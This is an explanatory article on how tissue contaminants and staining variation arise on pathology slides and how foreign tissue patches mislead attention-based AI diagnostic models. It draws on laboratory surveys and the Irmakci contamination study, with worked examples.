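# How foreign tissue and staining differences mislead AI pathology tools, and the case for pathologist oversight

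## How is a pathology slide made, and how does an AI model read it?

Histopathology is the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A surgeon or physician removes a piece of tissue, and a laboratory mounts slices of it on glass slides and stains them. A pathologist, a doctor who specialises in this work, reads the slides and writes a report that often determines the treatment. Many laboratories now scan their slides so that pathologists can read them on a screen. AI models can also process these scans, and developers have built models that detect cancer, grade tumours or estimate a quantity such as the age of a placenta.

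These models can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the patient's disease. A slide may contain another patient's tissue, a fold, a blurred area, or colours unlike those of the slides developers used to train the model. An artefact is any feature caused by handling, staining or imaging rather than disease. A contaminant is tissue that does not belong to the specimen, whether it comes from another patient or from another site in the same patient. The way laboratories make slides and models turn them into answers strongly affects how much harm these faults do and whether a pathologist reviewing the model's answer notices them.

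### From the patient to the screen

Tissue can be damaged before it reaches the laboratory. Instruments can crush it, and a surgeon who cuts with heat burns its edges. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a guide for computer scientists, lists a different artefact for every later step.

Tissue starts to break down as soon as it loses its blood supply, so staff put it into formalin, a formaldehyde solution that links its proteins together and firms it up. This process, called fixation, takes about 24 hours for a slice 4 mm thick, according to *Practical Guide to Specimen Handling in Surgical Pathology* (Lott, Tunnicliffe and colleagues, 2025), which recommends 6 to 72 hours for any clinical specimen. Too little time in formalin distorts the cells.

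A pathologist or a trained assistant then trims the specimen, a step laboratories call grossing. They describe and measure it, cut pieces no more than 3 to 4 mm thick, and put them into cassettes, small boxes that let fluid through. They sample only part of a large specimen such as a whole colon, so the choice of pieces limits what any later reader can find. They often paint the surgical edges with ink, which remains visible on the finished slide. A badly cleaned tool can transfer a scrap of the previous patient's tissue to the specimen.

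A processing machine then moves the cassettes, usually from many patients at once, through the same series of baths. Increasingly strong alcohol removes the water, xylene replaces the alcohol, and molten paraffin wax replaces the xylene. Any leftover water spoils the later staining. If the first alcohol is too strong, phosphate salts from the formalin come out of solution. Crumbs of tissue can also drift from one cassette to another, so Lott and colleagues advise staff to wrap bloody or crumbly samples.

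To embed the tissue, a technician sets it in a mould and surrounds it with more wax. The tissue's position in the block determines the angle of every slice, and a structure that lies at the wrong angle may hardly appear on the slide. Sponges or papers that held a small biopsy in place sometimes end up in the block too.

The technician shaves sections from the block with a microtome, a precision slicer. Routine sections are 4 to 5 microns thick (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). If a section is too thick, its nuclei overlap. Cutting also produces folds, tears, holes, scratches from a nicked blade, and "chatter", a regular ripple caused by blade vibration.

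The technician floats each section on a warm water bath to flatten it, then lifts it onto a glass slide. In the bath, a loose fragment from an earlier block can stick to the section, and pathologists call such a contaminant a floater. *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models* (Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues, 2023) describes three points where contaminants can enter, which are the trimming tool, the shared processor and the water bath.

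Unstained tissue is nearly transparent, so laboratories routinely stain it with haematoxylin and eosin (HE). Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colours most other things pink. Good eosin staining shows at least three shades, with muscle a deep red-pink, collagen paler and red blood cells orange-red. A stain can come out pale, dark or uneven, and staining varies between laboratories and from week to week within the same laboratory. Dammak and colleagues note that automatic staining machines reduce this variation but do not remove it.

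Finally, a technician or a machine glues a thin glass or plastic cover over the tissue. Air bubbles, dust and excess glue can get trapped underneath, and tissue that sticks out beyond the cover comes out blurred. This step, called coverslipping, may cause more problems than any other. *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, a study of automatic artefact detection on routine slides, links most of its artefact types other than folds to coverslipping.

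The scanner is a robotic microscope with a camera. It sets its focus from chosen points on the slide and photographs the tissue in tiles or strips, which software then stitches together. Faults at this stage include visible seams, stripes and areas out of focus. LaFriniere, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Tips to Assist Implementation of Whole Slide Imaging*, add that tissue too near the edge of the glass can fall outside the scanned area and be missing from the image. Small blurred spots show only at high magnification, so a quick check after scanning tends to miss them. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* reports that the pathologist usually finds them while making the diagnosis.

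The result is a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan of the entire slide. A large piece of tissue scanned at 40× magnification can produce an image of more than 100,000 by 100,000 pixels and a file of over 10 gigabytes. The file stores the image at several resolutions so that a viewer can zoom in and out, as on a digital map. One pixel typically spans about 0.5 microns of tissue at 20× and 0.25 microns at 40×, but two scanners both labelled 40× can differ in this by a factor of two.

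A pathologist who receives a bad slide can usually ask for a new coverslip or a fresh section from the tissue block, but, as Dammak and colleagues point out, an AI model can only use the image file it is given.

### From the image to a list of vectors

Ten billion pixels are too many for a typical network to process at once, so software first discards the bare glass. Irmakci and colleagues used the classic tool, Otsu's method, which picks the brightness threshold that best separates light pixels from dark ones. It tends to miss fatty tissue, which is pale, and newer pipelines often use a small trained network instead, as Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) did in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*. Neither method distinguishes the patient's tissue from anyone else's.

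The software cuts what remains into patches, small squares that are commonly 224 pixels wide. Schoenpflug and colleagues used patches of this size, at 1 micron per pixel, in their models for detecting a DNA-repair defect in bowel cancer. Each patch covered a square about 0.22 mm across, so a square centimetre of tissue would give roughly 2,000 patches.

A network called an encoder then converts every patch into a feature vector, a list of one or two thousand numbers. Patches that look alike get similar lists, which makes the lists useful even though the individual numbers have no labels like "gland" or "large nucleus".

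Older models used a general image network as the encoder. Irmakci and colleagues used two such networks, which produce vectors of 1,280 and 2,048 numbers. Both had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, rather than from tissue images. The team's 2023 results on contaminants may therefore not fully apply to current models, which mostly use a different kind of encoder.

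The current kind of model is the pathology foundation model, a large network that developers pre-train on many slides without diagnostic labels and then reuse for many tasks. *From Patches to Patients* (2026) describes these slides as coming from multiple organs, scanning protocols and hospitals. A common training method, called DINO, takes one patch, makes several altered copies (for example, cropped differently or with shifted colours), and adjusts the network until it gives matching outputs for the copies. Because pathologists don't have to label the slides, the training set can grow very large.

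And it has grown. PathDino, an early example, learned from about 11,000 slides, according to *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Learning for Histopathology Patch Embeddings* (2026). The four encoders in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) had far more:

| Encoder | Slides in pre-training | Adjustable parameters | Numbers per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
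| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 632 million | 2,560 |
| H-optimus-1 | over 1 million | 1.1 billion | 1,536 |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 681 million | 1,536 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 170,000 | 1.1 billion | 1,536 |

Few research groups can afford training on this scale. Most now use an existing encoder without changing it (a "frozen" encoder) and train only a small network on top of it. General image networks now serve largely as a baseline. *MOSAIC* (2026), a comparison of pathology encoders, includes one ImageNet model for this purpose. Some newer systems also pre-train the whole-slide stage. TITAN, for example, learned by matching slides to written reports, as *Pretraining Multiple Instance Learning Networks with Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2026) explains.

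### Attention pooling

At this point a slide is a set of perhaps 2,000 vectors, and the hospital's records usually contain only one label for the whole slide, cancer or no cancer. Nobody has marked which patches contain the tumour. Machine-learning researchers call training on such labels multiple instance learning. A slide counts as positive if at least one of its patches is positive.

The model has to boil the pile down to a single vector. It could take a plain average, but then a small tumour drowns among thousands of normal patches. It could keep only the largest values, and then a handful of patches can settle everything. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average in which the model learns the weights. Schoenpflug and colleagues still used this design, attention pooling, in 2026:

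$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i h_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches, $h_i$ is the feature vector of patch $i$, $a_i$ is the weight of that patch (its "attention"), and $z$ is the vector that stands for the whole slide. In the widely used gated version, the weights are

$$a_i = \frac{\exp\{w^{\top}(\tanh(V h_i) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(U h_i))\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\{w^{\top}(\tanh(V h_j) \odot \mathrm{sigm}(U h_j))\}}$$

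In this formula, $V$ and $U$ are matrices, tables of numbers that training adjusts. Each turns $h_i$ into a shorter list, 256 numbers long in the models of Irmakci and colleagues. The function $\tanh$ squeezes each number in the first list into the range from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid function, $\mathrm{sigm}$, squeezes each number in the second into the range from 0 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The second list acts as a gate, because an entry near 0 makes the matching product close to 0. Ilse and colleagues added the gate because $\tanh$ is close to a straight line for small inputs, which limits the patterns it can capture alone.

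The last learned item is $w$, another list of numbers. The operation $w^{\top}(\ldots)$ multiplies $w$ and the gated list entry by entry, then adds up the products to give one score for the patch. The exponential function $\exp$ turns that score into a positive number. The bottom of the fraction adds up these positive numbers over all patches, with $j$ running from 1 to $N$, so the weights always sum to 1. This keeps the scale of $z$ the same whether a slide has 200 patches or 20,000. For instance, three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

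Because an exponential is never zero, every patch left after background removal contributes something to $z$, including patches of foreign tissue. The weights have a fixed total, so any weight given to a contaminant leaves less for the patient's own tissue. The sum also does not depend on the patches' positions, so it makes no difference whether a fragment sat in the middle of the specimen or alone in a corner of the glass.

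A small final network, the classifier, converts $z$ into a score between 0 and 1, and the software reports disease if the score exceeds a threshold that the developers chose. The software can also colour each patch by its weight, producing a heat map that shows the pathologist which patches the model weighted most heavily. A high weight is only indirect evidence that a patch is diseased.

### Why there is no answer meaning "this does not belong here"

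The training slides determine every number in the pooling network and the classifier. A distribution shift is any difference between those slides and the ones the model is later used on, such as a new scanner, another batch of dye or different patients. It can occur even when all the slides are well made. Irmakci and colleagues give an example from their own hospital, which puts the membranes of a placenta and the umbilical cord into separate blocks, whereas guidelines support putting them together. A model trained on that hospital's membrane slides would have no umbilical cord in its training data, so it is uncertain how it would respond to slides from a hospital that follows the guidelines.

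Most pathology models perform one task, or a few related ones, on one kind of specimen. Paige Prostate, which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, detects cancer in needle biopsies of the prostate. In a generic model with that task and two possible answers, the classifier divides the space of all possible vectors into a "cancer" side and a "no cancer" side, and every $z$ falls on one of them. The model would therefore score a slide of pure bladder tissue, or even a photograph of a teapot, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the score would show low confidence. Developers have to build a separate output or a separate check to allow a third answer.

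A foundation model whose encoder was trained on many organs may well give bladder and prostate clearly different vectors, and a separate check could use that difference. But the classifier on top was still trained only on prostate slides and can give only two answers. *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Learning for Histopathology Patch Embeddings* also treats distribution shift as a problem that newer encoders have not fully solved, and recommends further training on local slides when these differ much from the pre-training data.

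### Counting the errors

Suppose a model reads 1,000 slides, of which 100 show a disease.

| | Reported as disease | Reported as no disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present (100) | 60 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| Disease absent (900) | 108 false positives | 792 true negatives |

A false positive is a healthy slide reported as diseased, and a false negative is a diseased slide reported as healthy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased slides that the model catches, and specificity is the share of healthy slides that it clears. Irmakci and colleagues trained a model to detect decidual arteriopathy, a disorder of blood vessels in the placental membranes. Its sensitivity was 0.60 and its specificity was 0.88. At those rates, in a made-up set of 100 diseased and 900 healthy slides, it would catch 60 of the diseased slides and clear 792 of the healthy ones.

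Accuracy is misleading when disease is rare. This model gets 852 of 1,000 slides right, but a program that always printed "no disease" would get 900 right. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this. It is 0.74 for the model and 0.5 for that program.

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive reports that are correct (60 of 168, or 0.36). It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, which here is 120/268, or 0.45. F1 depends on how common the disease is. With the same sensitivity and specificity but 500 diseased and 500 healthy slides, it would be 0.70, so F1 scores from different sets of slides are hard to compare.

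All of these figures change with the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not, because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased slide scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The placenta model had an AUC of 0.81.

Because the AUC does not depend on the threshold, it can miss a shift in the scores. If a new scanner raised every score by the same amount, the ordering and the AUC would stay the same, but more healthy slides would cross the threshold. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* reports a similar problem. The researchers first prepared the images at a slightly wrong scale and applied one encoder's colour settings to all four encoders. When they redid the work with the correct settings, the results on their internal data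 barely changed, but the hospital results, which depended on the threshold, did change.

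## How does foreign tissue get onto slides, and how do pathologists handle it?

Pathologists were counting stray tissue on slides long before people used AI to analyze them. Much of it gets there by accident, but some is predictable. For example, a prostate biopsy needle passes through the bowel or the skin and may carry some of that tissue into the sample. Developers can find out which predictable fragments to expect, but accidental ones can be almost any tissue, so it is hard to prepare a model for them.

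### Accidental contamination

Most foreign tissue that gets onto slides by accident does so in the laboratory. Gephardt and Zarbo (1996), in *Extraneous tissue in surgical pathology*, surveyed 275 laboratories for the College of American Pathologists (CAP). The laboratories attributed over 90% of the foreign tissue they found to their own work rather than to the operating room or the doctor's office.

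A fragment that arrives before the wax hardens becomes part of the block and can appear on every slide cut from it, while one that arrives later ends up on a single slide. When the laboratories in the CAP survey checked new slides, they judged that 59% of the contaminants had arrived on the slide and 28% were in the block.

Block contamination can start at the trimming bench. According to a review from the American Society of Cytopathology, the CAP survey identified sources there including gloves, cutting surfaces, saws, ink and fixing fluid. Fragments can also move between cassettes in transit. For *Tissue Contamination during Transportation of Formalin-Fixed, Paraffin-Embedded Blocks* (2022), Carll, Fuja and colleagues mixed cassettes of crumbly and spongy tissue in containers of formalin and sent them through a pneumatic tube, the air-driven pipe hospitals use for deliveries. The contamination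 rate was 14.9%, but the team set up conditions that favoured contamination, so this is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary work. They also found tumour cells in the fluid of containers at working benches and in waste from the tissue processor. Bladder lining, bowel cancer and placental tissue spread most readily.

Fragments that appear on only one slide are usually blamed on the water bath. *Extraneous Tissue* (Layfield, Witt and colleagues, 2011) attributed about 60% of floaters to it. The same share of floaters in the study (46 of 77) appeared in a single section, so the attribution seems to assume that such fragments come from the water bath.

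Foreign tissue could also come from the staining machine, where racks of slides from many patients pass through the same liquids. Platt, Sommer and colleagues tested this in *Tissue floaters and contaminants in the histology laboratory* (2009). According to the American Society of Cytopathology, they found tissue in only one of 13 water baths, while the stainers' first xylene and alcohol baths held between 8 and 101 fragments after a moderately busy day. For *Measurement of stainer bath contamination and evaluation of common mitigation strategies* (2012), Cahill and Pearson collected liquid from 72 stainers in 69 laboratories. Every stainer contained stray tissue, ranging from 3 to 3,018 fragments, and some fragments were cancer. The laboratories also ran blank slides with the last batch of the day. At least one blank slide picked up tissue in 57% of laboratories, and on average 2.3% of the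 blanks did.

*Fixation on Histology* (2020), from the National Society for Histotechnology (NSH), instead traces most floaters to trimming and embedding, based on DNA tests and barcode records. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Laboratories probably order DNA tests mainly when a fragment could affect the diagnosis, and such a fragment is more likely to be a solid piece in the block than a few cells from a stain bath.

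### Predictable contamination

Irmakci and colleagues use "systematic contaminants" to mean foreign tissue that results from the procedure used. For example, an endoscopic needle can pick up stomach tissue on its way to the pancreas. Doctors used to take most prostate biopsies through the rectum, so older slides are more likely to include bowel. Over the past decade, many have switched to going through the skin of the perineum, so newer slides are more likely to include skin and the tissue just beneath it. A model trained on an old archive may therefore have had many examples of bowel but hardly any of skin.

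The amounts can be much larger with placentas. Hospitals that put the cord in with the membranes usually include one slice of cord for every roll of membrane. Loose blood often arrives with the placenta, and Irmakci and colleagues estimate that it can easily make up a third of the tissue on a slide.

Bowel tissue in a prostate biopsy is the patient's own, so a DNA test would not show that it is foreign to the prostate. The pathologist has to know how the doctor took the sample and what other tissue normally comes with it.

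### How often it happens

The measured rate of floaters depends heavily on how hard people look for them. Layfield and colleagues reviewed the quality records for 521,661 slides and found 65 floaters, or about 0.01%. When they examined another 1,000 slides specifically for floaters, they found 12, or 1.2%, roughly a hundred times the recorded rate.

The CAP survey had a smaller gap of the same kind. In its prospective half, laboratories recorded contaminants on 0.6% of 321,757 slides. In its retrospective half, they re-examined 57,083 slides specifically for foreign tissue and found it on 2.9%. Contaminants in the prospective half were also more often close to the diagnostic tissue (60% against 25%), perhaps because pathologists doing routine work don't bother to record those farther away. More recently, *Erroneous Patient Tissue Contaminants in 1574 Surgical Pathology Slides* (Lamothe, Peric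 and colleagues, 2023) reported benign contaminants of a reasonable size on 52 slides, or 3.3%. A deliberate search therefore seems to find contaminants on about 3% of slides, and there is little sign that this rate has fallen since the 1990s.

The fragments are small, averaging 1 mm² according to Irmakci and colleagues, who cite Layfield and colleagues for the figure. That area is about 20 patches, each 0.22 mm across, or 1% of a square centimetre of tissue. It would be a much larger share of a thin needle biopsy.

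Few contaminants are dangerous. Irmakci and colleagues use an estimate that up to 3% of slides are contaminated. They report that 12.7% of contaminants appeared to be tumour and 0.4% of contaminants carried a high risk of causing a misdiagnosis. Their hospital makes 1 million slides a year, so they expect 30,000 to be contaminated, including 120 that are high-risk.

This sum mixes the two halves of the CAP survey. The 12.7% and the 0.4% come from the prospective half, where only 0.6% of slides had contaminants. In the retrospective half, the matching figures were 6.0% and 0.1%. Keeping each half's figures together gives a lower result:

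| Expected per 1 million slides | Prospective half | Retrospective half |
|---|---|---|
| Slides with a contaminant | 6,400 | 29,000 |
| Slides where the contaminant is tumour | 820 | 1,700 |
| Slides where it causes severe diagnostic difficulty | 26 | 29 |

The better estimate is therefore under 30 slides a year, not 120. Even this is shaky because it rests on so few slides. In the prospective half, 0.4% of the 2,074 contaminated slides is about eight, and in the retrospective half, 0.1% of the 1,653 is one or two. The laboratories were also rating how much difficulty a contaminant caused, not the risk of a wrong diagnosis. A fragment that completely fooled the pathologist would have caused no difficulty, so nobody would have counted it.

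DNA testing suggests that surveys done by eye miss some contamination. Patient Safety Solutions' *Stunning Lab Vulnerability* (2022) summarises a 2013 study by Pfeifer that tested about 13,000 prostate biopsy specimens. The study found unsuspected tissue from another patient in 0.67% of them, and another 0.26% had been swapped completely between patients. Averaged across types of practice, the contamination rate was 1.69%. These figures don't show how many diagnoses were wrong.

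Irmakci and colleagues cite a review of 276 legal cases against pathologists for misdiagnosis between 2004 and 2010, of which only one involved a floater. They suggest from this that the true error rate may be much lower than their calculation implies. That may be right, but legal claims are a poor way to count errors. Someone has to discover the mistake and trace it to the fragment, and the patient must have been harmed enough to make a case worthwhile.

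*Contamination of histology biopsy specimen* (Burke, McCaffrey and Mackle, 2009) describes a case that shows how such a count can miss an error. A 45-year-old man with no symptoms had routine biopsies for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The biopsies came back as "carcinoma in situ", the earliest stage of cancer. His doctors took more biopsies over three months, found no cancer, and concluded that contamination was the likely cause. If they had operated straight away and found no cancer, they might have assumed that the biopsy had removed the whole tumour.

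### How a pathologist spots a contaminant

Foreign tissue is easiest to spot when it comes from a different organ. Irmakci and colleagues write that a pathologist who sees prostate in a placenta should recognise both tissues, realise the prostate is there by mistake, and ignore it.

A fragment far from the specimen is also more likely to be foreign. A floater may lie on top of the patient's tissue and so come into focus at a different height. Lamothe and colleagues list size, folding and ink as further clues.

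These clues often fail when used alone. In the prospective half of the CAP survey, most contaminants were near the tissue the pathologist was assessing. Only 25% of the floaters in Layfield and colleagues' quality records lay above the plane of the patient's tissue. The focus clue is probably even weaker on a screen, because a routine scan usually stores one focal plane and the pathologist cannot focus on the others.

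Contaminants are hard to spot when they look like the specimen. Cahill and Pearson point out that ovarian tissue on a prostate slide is obvious, but a piece of ovarian cancer on another patient's ovarian slide is not. Glandular cancers from different organs also look much alike. Specialisation makes this worse because a laboratory that handles one kind of tissue will mostly produce contaminants of that kind.

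In a placenta, pathologists need to tell true clots from loose blood that came along with the specimen. Only true clots have pale and dark layers, called lines of Zahn. Irmakci and colleagues regard making this distinction as a core skill for pathologists.

### How laboratories settle doubt

A pathologist who is unsure whether a fragment is foreign can ask for a fresh section from the same block. MyPathologyReport's *Contaminant* explains that a contaminant inside the block will reappear in new sections, while a floater that landed on the slide will not. This does not always settle the question, because a tiny real tumour can also disappear as the technician cuts deeper, and a fragment that reappears could still be another patient's.

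The next step is to find out where the fragment might have come from. The American Society of Cytopathology advises pathologists to check the patient's history and how the doctor took the sample, then ask the staff who handled the specimen what else they were working on and whether anything went wrong. Another specimen processed at about the same time may match the fragment. In *Successful identification of a neoplastic tissue contaminant in surgical pathology*, Anderson, Amin and Bernacki (2022) traced a tumour fragment in a block to its source.

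Software can help find a floater's source. Irmakci and colleagues mention a version of the image search system Yottixel that Pantanowitz and colleagues adapted for this purpose. The pathologist marks the suspicious fragment, and the software looks for slides with similar patches. In a 2021 test, the team made a slide with two floaters and put the original tumours among 2,325 scanned slides. The search repeatedly placed a correct match in its top three results. That is encouraging, but the test used one artificial slide and did not require the software to detect the floaters. Yottixel has since scored poorly in broader retrieval tests, even with foundation models as its encoders, so the result may not hold up in a busy laboratory's archive.

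If a visual match is not enough, the laboratory can compare DNA. One method uses fluorescent probes that attach to the X and Y chromosomes, which only helps if the two patients are of different sexes. A more general method examines short tandem repeats (STRs), places in the DNA where a short sequence occurs several times in a row. The number of repeats varies between people, so comparing many STRs can show whether two samples came from the same person. The laboratory tests the suspect fragment alongside blood or tissue that definitely came from the patient. *STR typing from punched FFPE tissues* applies the method to tissue punched out of wax blocks in a case of suspected contamination.

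STR tests need little DNA, but a floater may contain too little even for them, and it may appear on only one slide. A mutation next to a repeat can also cause a false result. Cahill and Pearson add that the tests are slow and expensive, and that a new biopsy, the remaining option, carries risk and is not always possible.

Laboratories should record foreign tissue whatever the outcome. Libre Pathology's *Tissue floater* advises pathologists to investigate and report any malignant tissue that seems foreign to the case. But in the CAP survey, 24% of laboratories kept no record of foreign tissue, and in 2023 Lamothe and colleagues still described contamination as underreported.

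### Training

US pathology training treats recognizing floaters as an early skill. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education's *Pathology Milestones* (2019) describes five levels of competence for residents. Level 1 includes knowledge of normal tissue. At Level 2, residents should identify problems with a specimen's integrity, and the document names floaters as an example. They should resolve such problems with help at Level 3 and alone at Level 4, the goal for graduation.

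These are teaching targets, and they don't measure how often qualified pathologists catch a contaminant. The surveys don't measure that either, because they have no independent count of missed contaminants.

### Prevention

Most preventive rules involve keeping specimens apart and cleaning between them. LaFriniere and colleagues tell staff to handle one specimen from one patient at a time. ACGME guidance for residents adds rinsing tools between cases. The Anatomical Pathology Patient Interest Association's *General Tissue Handling Guidelines* (2022) require staff to clean the water bath between blocks, and NSH also recommends regularly cleaning the wells that hold the embedding forceps. According to ASCP's *Tissue Contamination During Transportation of FFPE Blocks*, wrapping with mesh bags or filter paper reduced contamination in transit in Carll and colleagues' experiment but did not stop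 it.

Laboratories have adopted some of these measures more widely than others. In 1994, almost all laboratories in the CAP survey used lens paper, filter bags or sponges for small specimens, and 98% had written rules for changing the fluids in tissue processors. Only 65% had rules for keeping water baths free of stray tissue.

Contamination from stain baths may be the hardest to prevent. The American Society of Cytopathology suggests filtering the liquids and leaving the slides most likely to shed cancer cells until last. Yet Cahill and Pearson found no less tissue in the baths of laboratories that changed or filtered their liquids more often. They compared different laboratories rather than testing a change within one, so filtering might still help. They also proposed research into staining each slide individually. Both worked for Ventana Medical Systems, a maker of staining machines, so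 it would be better if someone else ran that study.

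## What does foreign tissue do to a diagnostic model?

Surveys of floaters show how often pathologists find foreign tissue on slides, but not how it affects a model. Only one team, Irmakci and colleagues at Northwestern University in Chicago, appears to have tested that directly. They trained four models, added measured amounts of foreign tissue to the test slides, and counted the new errors. Every model got worse with at least one kind of tissue. For three of the four, one foreign patch per 100 was enough to cause measurable errors. Northwestern's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, ‘mistakes can happen’* describes this as the first study of how contamination affects machine-learning models.

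### How the team set it up

Three of the models analyzed placentas and one analyzed prostate biopsies. The team picked the placenta tasks to represent three common jobs in pathology: finding a small abnormal area, estimating a quantity from the overall look of the tissue, and classifying a known abnormality.

| Task | Data | Baseline result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect decidual arteriopathy in the membranes | 2,336 placentas, one slide each | Balanced accuracy 0.74, AUC 0.81 |
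| Estimate gestational age (weeks of pregnancy) | 846 placentas, up to three slides each | Average error 1.66 weeks |
| Sort lesions into infarct, clot, fibrin deposit or none | 833 placentas, one slide each | Accuracy 0.89 |
| Detect cancer in needle biopsies of the prostate | 2,602 blocks from 647 patients, one to three slides each | Accuracy 0.923, AUC 0.954 |

The third task involved infarcts, which are areas that have lost their blood supply, and fibrin, a clotting protein that can build up around the villi. Villi are the branching fronds that make up most of the placenta. For each task, the team kept 15% or 20% of the cases for testing.

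The foreign tissue came from nine slides, one each of low-grade bladder tumour, loose blood from a placenta, colon adenoma (a benign growth that can turn into cancer), fallopian tube, placenta, enlarged but benign prostate, skin with a mole, small bowel, and umbilical cord. The team checked that these slides were not themselves contaminated and scanned them on the same scanner as the patients' slides.

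The researchers ran each contaminant slide through the encoder, drew patches from it at random, and added those patches' feature vectors to the patient's list, rather than pasting images of one tissue onto another. "10% contaminant" means ten foreign patches for every 100 of the patient's own. They kept all the patient's own patches unchanged, so any change in the model's answer had to come from the added ones. Attention pooling ignores where patches lie on the slide, so for the model this is much the same as a fragment lying next to the specimen on the glass.

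### What happened to each model

The arteriopathy model was already weak, missing 40% of the diseased slides without contamination. Adding 1% prostate tissue cut its balanced accuracy from 0.74 to 0.69, and adding 10% cut it to almost 0.5, the level of random guessing. Bladder, fallopian tube and blood lowered it similarly in larger amounts. Surprisingly, small bowel, fallopian tube and bladder produced false positives, while blood, umbilical cord and prostate produced false negatives. Cord would be the most common contaminant for this model, because some hospitals put cord and membranes in the same block, but accuracy fell only slightly even with as much cord as membrane.

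Bladder tissue made the gestational age model underestimate every placenta's age by a similar amount. At 30% bladder, the average error reached 6.87 weeks, so the model would date a week-40 placenta to roughly week 33. Pathologists associate a placenta that looks too young for its dates with diabetes in pregnancy, so this error could point to a disorder the mother doesn't have. Yet R², a common measure of how well estimates track the true values, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. As the team calculated it, R² mostly reflects whether the estimates are in the right order, which they still were, so a developer who monitored only R² would have missed the problem.

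The 2023 preprint gives conflicting figures for smaller amounts of bladder. Its results section reports an average error of 2.37 weeks at 5% bladder and 3.36 weeks at 10%. Its abstract reports 2.371 weeks at 10%, up from a baseline of 1.626 rather than 1.66. Irmakci and colleagues repeated the second set of figures in the 2024 journal abstract. The average error therefore rose by about five days at either 5% or 10% bladder, depending on which figures are correct.

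The lesion model performed well with most tissues but misclassified loose blood as clots. In a test set of only about 125 cases, it wrongly reported a clot in four cases at baseline, about 26 with 20% blood and about 64 with 70% blood, mostly in normal placentas. Loose blood can easily take up a third of a placental slide, which is 50% in the study's units, so ordinary slides fall within this range. The harm to patients is probably limited, because these clots have no clear clinical significance. They matter to pathologists mainly because they are common and easy to confuse with the other lesions.

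Both abstracts call these errors "false negative" diagnoses of clots, but the results show false positives. The errors barely changed balanced accuracy, which fell only from 0.894 to 0.891 at 20% blood. The team attributes this to the other categories staying accurate, but that can't be the full explanation, because over 20 new errors among 125 cases should lower the average across four categories by at least 0.04. The extra blood may also have helped the model find real clots it had been missing, which would offset some of the loss.

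The prostate model reacted most strongly to bladder tissue. At baseline, it reported cancer in 20 of 314 cancer-free cases. That rose to 51 with 10% bladder and to 197 with equal amounts of bladder and prostate. Colon and fallopian tube caused smaller errors. The 10% condition is fairly realistic for a needle core, which is roughly 1 mm wide and 15 mm long, so a floater of average size (1 mm²) would equal about 7% of one core.

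The team then tried a worst case. They took the ten patches of the bladder slide that the model weighted most heavily and added the same ten to every biopsy. The model now reported cancer in 306 of 316 cancer-free cases, or 97%. (The baseline uses a denominator of 314, but the rate rounds to 97% either way.)

According to both abstracts, these ten patches cover 0.033 mm², which looks like an error. At the 20× magnification given in the methods, ten patches of 224 by 224 pixels cover about 0.14 mm²; the published area fits 40×. Even 0.14 mm² is only a seventh of the area of an average floater.

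### How a small fragment can change the answer

An attention model can give a small fragment far more weight than its size would suggest. Suppose a cancer-free biopsy has 100 patches, and ten patches of bladder have landed beside it. Let the raw attention score, or logit, be 0 for each of the patient's patches and 2 for each bladder patch. The bladder's share of the attention is then

$$s = \frac{10\,e^{2}}{100\,e^{0} + 10\,e^{2}} = \frac{73.9}{173.9} \approx 0.425$$

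The bladder is 9% of the patches but takes 42% of the attention.

Next, suppose the classifier would score each of the patient's patches at −1 and each bladder patch at +3, with anything above 0 meaning cancer. If the classifier is a plain weighted sum, the slide's score is the weighted average of the patch scores:

$$0.575 \times (-1) + 0.425 \times 3 \approx +0.70$$

The model reports cancer. If every patch had equal weight, the score would be −0.64 and the slide would pass as healthy. With these numbers, five bladder patches are enough to change the result:

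| Bladder patches added to 100 | Share of attention | Slide score | Slide score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | −0.72 | −0.96 |
| 4 | 23% | −0.09 | −0.85 |
| 5 | 27% | +0.08 | −0.81 |
| 10 | 42% | +0.70 | −0.64 |

It takes even less foreign tissue to change the answer when a slide's score is already near the threshold. If the patient's patches scored −0.2 instead of −1, a single bladder patch would raise the slide's score just above the threshold, to +0.02. This is probably why 1% contamination already had an effect. A weak model such as the arteriopathy one has many slides near its threshold, so a small shift in score changes many answers.

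Foreign tissue can also make a model miss cancer by drawing attention away from it. Suppose a biopsy has 95 healthy patches (logit 0, score −1) and five cancerous ones (logit 3, score +3). The cancerous patches get 51% of the attention and the slide scores +1.06, so the model correctly reports cancer. If the slide also has 20 foreign patches with a logit of 3 but a score of −1, like healthy tissue, they get 67% of the attention. The cancer's share drops to 17% and the slide's score falls to −0.33, so the model reports no cancer. Jeffery Goldstein, the study's corresponding author, told Northwestern University that attention is "zero sum".

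These logits are invented, but the study found a similar pattern. A patch of foreign tissue often got more attention than a patch of the patient's own. The gestational age model gave the average prostate patch twice the weight of the average placenta patch. This ratio is smaller than the 7.4 in the example, but it is an average over all the prostate patches, a few of which could have had much higher weights.

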